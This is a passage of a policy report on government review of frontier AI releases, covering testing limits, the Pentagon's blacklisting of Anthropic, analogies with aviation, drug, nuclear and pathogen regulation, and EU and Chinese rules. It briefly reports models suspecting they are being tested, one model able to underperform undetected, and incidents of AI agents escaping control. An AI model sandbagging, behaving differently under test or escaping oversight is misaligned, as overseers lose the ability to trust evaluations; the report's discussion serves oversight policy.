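|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | $0.33 million |
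| CAISI under the House bill | $20 million | $0.67 million |
| UK AISI, estimated | $60–80 million | $2–2.7 million |
| CAISI, Obernolte's estimate of need | $100 million | $3.3 million |

These amounts overstate what either institute could spend on a review, because both have other work. And $100 million is a small sum in this industry; Anthropic offered that much in free use of Mythos Preview alone.

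Qualified staff may be harder to get than money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in private companies. He wants them to join the government for limited "tours of duty". This could work for testing, where recent experience inside a developer is useful, but many of the testers would be judging companies they had left or hoped to join.

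### What tests cannot yet show

More staff would not solve some problems, because nobody knows how to measure some of what a reviewer would want to know. Testers can count the software flaws a model finds, but they have no agreed measure of how likely it is to escape its developer's control. Anthropic's sandbox test and the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach measured different things, so comparing their scores does not show whether Mythos 5.2 or Astra is safer. Nobody has established what score would be low enough for release, either.

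Models also become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, testers can't tell how far its ability exceeds the test. Harder tests take a long time to build. Timing three people on each of 100 40-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six years of one person's time.

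A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, so a clean result is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested. The 5.2 models' suspicion that they were being tested and Astra's ability to underperform undetected are warning signs, though neither shows that a model has fooled a reviewer to get released.

Rare failures would be difficult to find even if models never detected that they were being tested. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its tasks, its chance of passing *n* independent tests without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that misbehaves once in 100 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests (0.99^300). One that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks has a 97 per cent chance of passing them, but it would misbehave about 100 times a day if customers gave it a million daily tasks.

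Developers face the same limits, so these limits are not a reason to leave the decision to them. But officials cannot certify that a model they approve is safe, and a reviewer who required proof of safety would never approve any model.

### Why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute that followed, largely from facts neither side contested. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the military used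 the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

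Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a phase-out of up to six months for some. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

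The government's main argument was about who has authority over the military. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". According to Michael, Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company for permission if they needed an exception during an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of a war. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to carry out mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal, or to build weapons that operate without human involvement.

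Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, should make military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports his argument that Anthropic was restricting two broad kinds of use, not individual operations. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

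The government is right that a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. A commander who has to call a company during an attack has lost some control of the operation to someone voters did not choose. But a company that refuses to sell a product for certain purposes does not control the army, which can buy from someone else. Allowing "all lawful uses" also gives the executive branch a good deal of discretion, because its own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and a court may never hear about a secret programme. If neither side wanted the disputed uses, as Parnell's statement suggests, they were arguing about who could later decide to allow them.

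### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation and the federal ban in March, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

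The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation and in April refused to suspend it, describing the harm to Anthropic as financial and "relatively contained" compared with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the case history. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. It said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront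 enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The two rulings rest partly on different ways Anthropic might interfere. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals court was concerned with how Anthropic designs Claude, and the company could put new restrictions into a later model. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it and would have a good chance of noticing if it refused ordinary military tasks.

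The appeals court's reading could also leave developers facing conflicting government demands. In June, Commerce officials wanted Anthropic to make Fable 5 refuse more requests, while the Pentagon was treating built-in refusals as a reason to exclude the company. A developer can offer the public and the military different versions, as Anthropic does, but it still needs to know which refusals each department will accept.

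Both rulings were in force in late November 2026, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies could use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

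This dispute was about what one customer, the Pentagon, could do with a product, not whether the public should get it. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and was not trying to protect anyone from a release. Someone can consistently hold that Anthropic may refuse to sell Claude for autonomous warfare and that it should not decide alone to release a model that helps people attack power grids. The case is relevant to public oversight because it shows how the government that would oversee developers treated one that publicly disagreed with it.

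### Capture by industry

CAISI is at risk of capture because a developer could end its testing agreement after an embarrassing finding. CAISI also has a promotional role. Its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and two of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March concerned adoption of American AI. An official who has to help companies sell their models abroad may hesitate to publish evidence that one of them is dangerous.

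This is a reason to worry about capture, but it isn't evidence that CAISI has softened a result. OpenAI has asked for CAISI to get more money and support, which could mean that it wants a competent tester or expects a lenient one.

Obernolte's bill, which a House committee approved unanimously, would establish CAISI in law. That would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish, but its staff would still work under the commerce secretary. CAISI would also still depend on developers' consent for access unless Congress required them to give it. Publishing test results, as Budd wants, would let outsiders notice if testers were lenient with a company, though testers would have to withhold details that could help attackers. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would also help, but banning everyone who had worked for a leading developer would exclude many of the people who understand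 the models best.

### Political favouritism

Officials can also use a review to reward allies and punish critics. The evidence for this danger is stronger. Judge Lin found after a full review of the record that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, although the appeals court rejected a similar claim about the other designation. Burns's removal suggests that hostility towards the company also affected who could lead the testing institute. Michael, who called Anthropic's conduct "hostile" in the memo justifying the designation, now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He is also setting up the system through which Anthropic and its competitors are to report their failures.

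In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings, while others think the connection could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, because a tester close to the president has more influence on decisions but is less free to contradict him.

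The usual safeguards are written criteria, a chance for the company to respond, and an independent court. The Pentagon case shows how far each can fall short. Under one of the two laws, Hegseth had to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He asserted this in his letter, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives he had considered. Under the other law, the appeals court treated procedural shortcomings as harmless because a proper process would not have changed his decision, according to Anthropic's petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If courts take that view, an official who has already made up his mind has little reason to hear the company first.

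Court review helped Anthropic. Judge Lin suspended the federal ban within a month and struck it down after six months. But she relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which a company could seldom use against an export order. To show retaliation, a company would need evidence of the officials' motives. Anthropic could point to public posts by Trump and Hegseth, but more careful officials would not leave such evidence.

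Congress is considering a narrower fix. A pending defence bill would bar the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post. The bill would rule out this penalty but leave officials with others, such as delaying a review. An agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would be harder to pressure, though the president might still choose them and the courts might let him dismiss them.

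### A government that keeps the best models for itself

A government could restrict a dangerous model for everyone else and go on using it. Intelligence services have a particular interest in doing so, because software flaws are more useful for spying before they are fixed. The NSA has this interest, and the June order lets its director decide which models the voluntary review covers. There is no public evidence that the agency has held back a release for this reason. But in April, while the White House opposed giving more companies access to Mythos Preview, the NSA was beginning to use it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

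The danger extends to people at home. A model that can search millions of messages or control many weapons lets a few officials do work that once required thousands of people, some of whom might have refused an unlawful order. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for firm limits on such uses within democracies. Anthropic tried to set such limits by contract through its two restrictions.

Contracts are a weak safeguard on government use of AI. Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was obeying the restrictions in its contract, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. A law could bind every supplier and agency, but someone with access to classified work would have to check that officials obeyed it. Inspectors and congressional committees can do this if agencies tell them which AI systems they are using.

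Hurel's proposal to limit the government's access in time and scope would help with models that officials receive for testing. Congress could go further and bar agencies from using a blocked model for anything except testing it and repairing software. This would be hard to enforce, since a search for flaws to repair also finds flaws that spies can exploit. Leaving releases to companies would not remove the danger either, because a developer can choose to sell its best model only to the government.

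## How is the release of other dangerous technologies controlled?

In the United States, a company needs a federal agency's approval before it can sell a new airliner or drug, or run a nuclear reactor. Scientists who want to experiment on dangerous pathogens need official approval mainly when the government pays for the work. People who want public oversight of AI cite all four systems. Amodei thinks today's models are most like cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He adds that the most powerful models may one day be closer to nuclear material for weapons.

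| Field | Who tests | Who decides | Standard | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The manufacturer | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of the work | Compliance with detailed safety rules | Production checks, incident reports, grounding |
| Drugs | The company, in trials on people | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh its risks | Side-effect reports, new warnings, withdrawal |
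| Nuclear power | The applicant, with checks by officials | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | Inspectors at the plant, orders to shut down |
| Pathogen research | The laboratory and its institution | The agency that funds the work | Benefits that justify the risks | Progress reports, loss of funding |

### Aircraft and the manufacturer's own inspectors

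An aircraft manufacturer must show that a design meets the safety rules, and the FAA must confirm that it does. The agency lacks the staff to check everything itself, so Congress lets it delegate work to the manufacturer's employees, whom the company pays but who act for the government. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years and gave manufacturers more authority in 2005. The FAA intended to reserve new and safety-critical designs for its own engineers. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

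This seemed to work for years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But in October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft flown by foreign airlines crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions, and had added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

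The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might have required more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed. A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

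Meanwhile the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. That month, Boeing surveyed its employees who represented the FAA, and 39 per cent of those who answered reported "undue pressure".

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other investigators found similar problems. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Its auditors also doubted that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. The House committee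 inferred that an aircraft can comply with the rules and still be unsafe.

After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that clears each finished MAX to fly. From September 2025 it let Boeing issue some certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. Their findings on production quality were comparable, so the FAA gave the whole task back to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Alternating like this is a good way to check whether a company's inspectors are as strict as the government's. But it worked on a routine task, and the failure with MCAS was in judging a new design.

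Closer scrutiny can also be slow. Boeing introduced a larger version, the MAX 10, in 2017 and expected to deliver the first one in 2023. The FAA approved it on 20 October 2026, and deliveries should begin in 2027, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Technical problems also contributed to the delay.

Aircraft engineers can calculate safety in a way that AI developers cannot. The FAA expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If a system fails only when two independent sensors both fail, the chance in any hour is 1 in 10 billion (1/100,000 × 1/100,000). If it relies on one sensor, as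 MCAS did, the chance is still 1 in 100,000. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and a second filter may add little protection if the same jailbreak gets past both.

The lesson about delegation does apply to AI. CAISI is small and developers know their own models best, so officials will have to rely on company tests for much of their evidence. Officials can safely leave routine tests to the developer if they sometimes repeat those tests themselves, but they should examine new and dangerous capabilities directly. The developer should also have to report alarming results and significant changes. Mythos Preview, like MCAS, changed significantly after officials first examined it.

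### Drugs and the cost of delay

A drug company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then runs trials on people, usually starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA can block a trial before it starts, and it reviews the results before the company may sell the drug. It aims to decide on most new drugs within 10 months of accepting an application, or six months for urgent ones. Most of the seven to eight years that Amodei gives for the whole process is therefore spent on trials rather than official review, though the FDA's requirements partly determine how long the trials last.

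Until 1962 a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly asked for better safety evidence, which kept the drug off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children elsewhere. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs worked. It also made them wait for approval, because the old system had depended on an official finding a reason to object in time.

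The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little gain in their quality, though others attributed part of the fall to a shortage of scientific leads. The victims of a delay are also hard to identify. Parents knew that thalidomide had injured their children, but the death of a patient while a good drug is under review is seldom counted among the regulator's mistakes.

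In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years. On these figures, the old reviews had been too slow. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, more staff can speed up reviews without making them worse, but a deadline alone may push reviewers into approving the hardest cases too soon.

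Drug trials also miss some dangers. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a longer trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

Advocates of a similar system for AI point to its stages. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that frontier developers all build models in much the same sequence, so a regulator would have natural points at which to check them. It also predicts that developers would share more safety information if approval depended on it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody knows how likely the worst harms are, and those harms can spread to people who never used the model.

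A drug's molecule also stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model or its safeguards every few weeks. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but customers use models for purposes nobody listed. A trial can measure what a drug does to the patients who take it. It could not measure a model's worst harm in the same way, because that harm would come from a few attackers, whom no trial could recruit. As with drugs, a regulator could still require that a model reach more people in stages, collect reports at each stage and keep the power to withdraw it. Developers already release some models in stages, but they decide for themselves when to move to the next stage.

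### Nuclear power and the price of safety

A company that wants to build a reactor submits a detailed safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission's staff review it, an independent committee of experts advises the commission, and people the plant would affect can ask for a hearing. Once the plant is running, NRC inspectors work there permanently, and the commission can order it to shut down.

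No radiation release from a US commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public. But utilities have finished very few new reactors since the 1990s, and people disagree about whether licensing is the reason. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in 1990 that constantly changing safety rules had roughly quadrupled the cost of a plant, partly because builders had to redo finished work. If people burned more coal as a result, the rules may have led to more deaths from air pollution. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels.

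Other evidence points to causes besides regulation. Utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors but built similar designs repeatedly.

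The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia show why the dispute is hard to settle. Licensing took about four years, from 2008 to 2012. Construction took more than 11, and the cost grew from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The licensing review was a small part of the delay, but critics can argue that strict rules also made construction slower and more expensive. Licensing probably contributed to the stagnation without being its only cause.

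Adding rules did not always improve safety. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island criticised the NRC for concentrating on compliance with regulations, and warned that a very large and complex body of rules can harm safety. Forty years later, the House committee made much the same criticism of aircraft certification.

Nuclear material is much easier to control than an AI model. Enriched uranium is scarce and hard to produce, and inspectors can count it. A thief can copy a model's weights any number of times, and the owner still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven American security regimes, including nuclear and chemical ones, and found that such regimes work less well if they lack a capable authority, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or penalties.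 For AI, those checks would have to start before release, while the developer still has the only copies.

Two nuclear practices would suit AI. The first is to separate the regulation of a technology from its promotion, as Congress did in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both for nuclear power. CAISI has a similar conflict because it has a duty to defend American AI companies against foreign rules. The second is to use permanent inspectors, who would help because some of the worst AI incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. The argument over costs also suggests that officials should settle their requirements before a developer spends heavily on a model, and change them midway only for a serious reason.

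### Pathogen research and the H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, finished studies of how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. The US government had helped pay for both. Officials began to debate publication only after the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference.

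The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the panel recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The panel's advice was not binding, and the government could only ask the journals to comply. Officials wanted to give the missing details to scientists and health authorities who needed them, but found no workable way to do it.

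In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including both teams, announced a pause in this kind of research. It was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the American panel looked at revised versions and changed its mind, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government, which treated Fouchier's paper as an export, granted him a licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

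Supporters of publication argued that the findings would help countries watch for dangerous strains, while opponents feared that someone would misuse them or cause an accident by repeating the work. By the time the panel changed its mind, it had new information and knew that limited sharing was impractical, so the change does not settle which side was right. The case shows how much can depend on expert judgement when there is no agreed measure of the risk.

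The US government then moved the decision earlier. In 2012 it told agencies to identify risky projects among the research they funded, and in 2017 it introduced a pre-funding review of work likely to create especially dangerous pathogens. In May 2025 President Trump suspended funding for a broad category of such research until officials wrote a stricter policy. Separate laws require laboratories to register if they hold certain pathogens, whoever pays for the work. But a review tied to public funding can miss private research, and it would give officials little control over AI companies that fund their own models.

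Nobody can recall model weights or a scientific paper after publication, so open-weight models should also be reviewed early. Reviewing a model before training is harder than reviewing an experiment in advance, because a scientist can usually say what an experiment is meant to produce, but a developer may not know which dangerous skills a model will acquire. Officials could check security before training begins, but they could not judge whether the weights are safe to publish until the model is finished.

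Models that stay on a developer's servers avoid part of the problem officials faced in 2012. A scientist who has read the full method can't be made to forget it and can pass it on, but a developer can end an organisation's access to a model.

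## What do the EU, the UK, China and US states require?

Of these governments, only China in practice requires companies to get official clearance before offering a model to the public, largely to control what people can read. The European Union lets companies release models without prior clearance, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, its executive, has been able to restrict or withdraw a model. Britain tests models only with the developers' agreement. California and New York require developers to disclose information, but their laws don't let officials stop a release.

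| Degree | EU | China | UK | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Yes, to the Commission | Yes, to the internet regulator | No rule for frontier models | Yes, to the state and the public |
| Independent testing | The Commission can demand access | Officials test the service | By agreement | No |
| Notice with time to object | Notice during development, but no waiting period | Part of the filing process | No | No |
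| Power to block or withdraw | Yes, within the EU | Yes | No specific power | No |
| Prior licence | No | In effect, for public services | No | No |

### Before and after an EU release

The EU's AI Act has a category similar to the frontier model, the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting rule. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text of the act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs, so the notice should usually come before the model is finished. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add other models to the category on its own initiative.

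*Article 55* of the act requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft and tampering. Open-weight models at this level are not exempt, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The act leaves the details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties in another adequate way.

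Suppose a company that has just signed plans its first launch for 30 June. It must settle its safety framework by 16 June at the latest and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, which means by 23 June. Before the launch it must also complete a full risk assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Its report on the model itself is normally due only by launch day. Officials may therefore have only a week before launch to review the company's general rules, and may not see the results for this model until launch day unless the company shares them early.

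After the launch, the company has to keep monitoring the model, repeat the assessment if the risks change materially, and review its framework at least once a year. The code also gives the company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Under Commitment 4 of the EU code, the developer decides, at least at first, whether a model's risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria, applies them to its model and decides whether to go ahead. Just Security calls this the central problem with the European rules. The act requires Anthropic, for example, to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it does not specify by how much or how to measure the reduction.

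OpenAI applied its own test when it decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Under the code, the company would be expected to write down and justify that test, but it would still choose the test itself.

The code does restrict the company somewhat. The company has to define risk levels in advance and describe the safeguards each would require, so it cannot easily invent a lenient standard for a model it has already finished. If it changes the framework, it has to record how and why. It must also explain whether and how governments influence its decision to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

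The Commission can also disagree with the company, because following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act. Officials could find that a company met its own criteria and still failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Anthropic's policy gives no outsider that power. The Commission might still struggle to prove in court that a company accepted too much risk, because there is no agreed level of acceptable risk.

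Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, says a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she allows that such warnings may be marketing, according to cash.ch's Swiss news report *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If this became a rule, it would punish candour, because a developer that tested less or kept quiet about the results could carry on selling.

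### What the Commission can now do

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the act. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The European Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* in July 2026. Under it, testers can ask a company for a model's weights, the source code and anything else the company's own employees can access. They can also have the company switch off logs of their activity so that the company can't learn their methods. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months.

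Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer that refuses such a request, breaks the act or denies access. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

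The Commission can act sooner in an emergency. The July regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach of the act. This is the nearest European equivalent to the US order against Fable 5, but EU officials have to identify a rule that the developer seems to have broken, which the US Commerce Department did not do.

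The other European safeguards apply mainly to fines. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. The regulation does not guarantee those 21 days before an interim measure, so a European shutdown could be nearly as sudden as the American one. A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to order an emergency ban. The act mentions restricting and withdrawing models, but the detailed arrangements it authorises the Commission to write are for evaluations and fines, and a court would have to decide whether these can include such a ban.

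A European order also applies only within the EU. If the Commission kept a model off the EU market, a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a hospital in Germany. Some large developers would fix a model for everyone to avoid losing the European market. But the Commission cannot make a developer withhold a model from Americans, and it could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

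### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission prefers technical talks with developers and keeps its formal powers as a fallback. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed officials on their summer hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets, one to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

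In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and in November the Commission sent both companies more questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

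The Commission had announced no forced evaluations, withdrawals or fines by late November. That month, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they complain that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask for staff who can check claims about computing power and test results.

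Four months is a short time to investigate a company, and a fine based on a weak case could fail in court. The Commission may also lack staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Political pressure may make the Commission more cautious. Soares recounts that when the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened a "very big price".

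The summer's incidents also raised doubt about whether the act covers testing, because most of them happened in tests and the act excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says this broad reading could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies.

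On that reading, the Commission gains its power only after the escape. It is in a stronger position when the company also sells the model in Europe, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the code's duty to manage risks then covers development as well as release. A model that a company builds only for its own use remains the hardest case.

### China's assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, regulate services that generate text, images and other content for the public. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot easily could.

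The written rules do not require a licence. The earlier regulation on algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, gives a company ten working days to file after it starts a service. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required an assessment before launch, but the final text omits that wording. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, still expects companies to complete a separate filing for generative AI before they open a service to the public. Provincial officials check the application and test the model, and the national office then decides. A company that launches without a filing risks an order to suspend the service. The regulator publishes the names of the services that have completed the process, and there were 346 by the end of March 2025.

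TC260-003, a technical standard officials published in 2024, explains what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, harming the country's image or promoting terrorism. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

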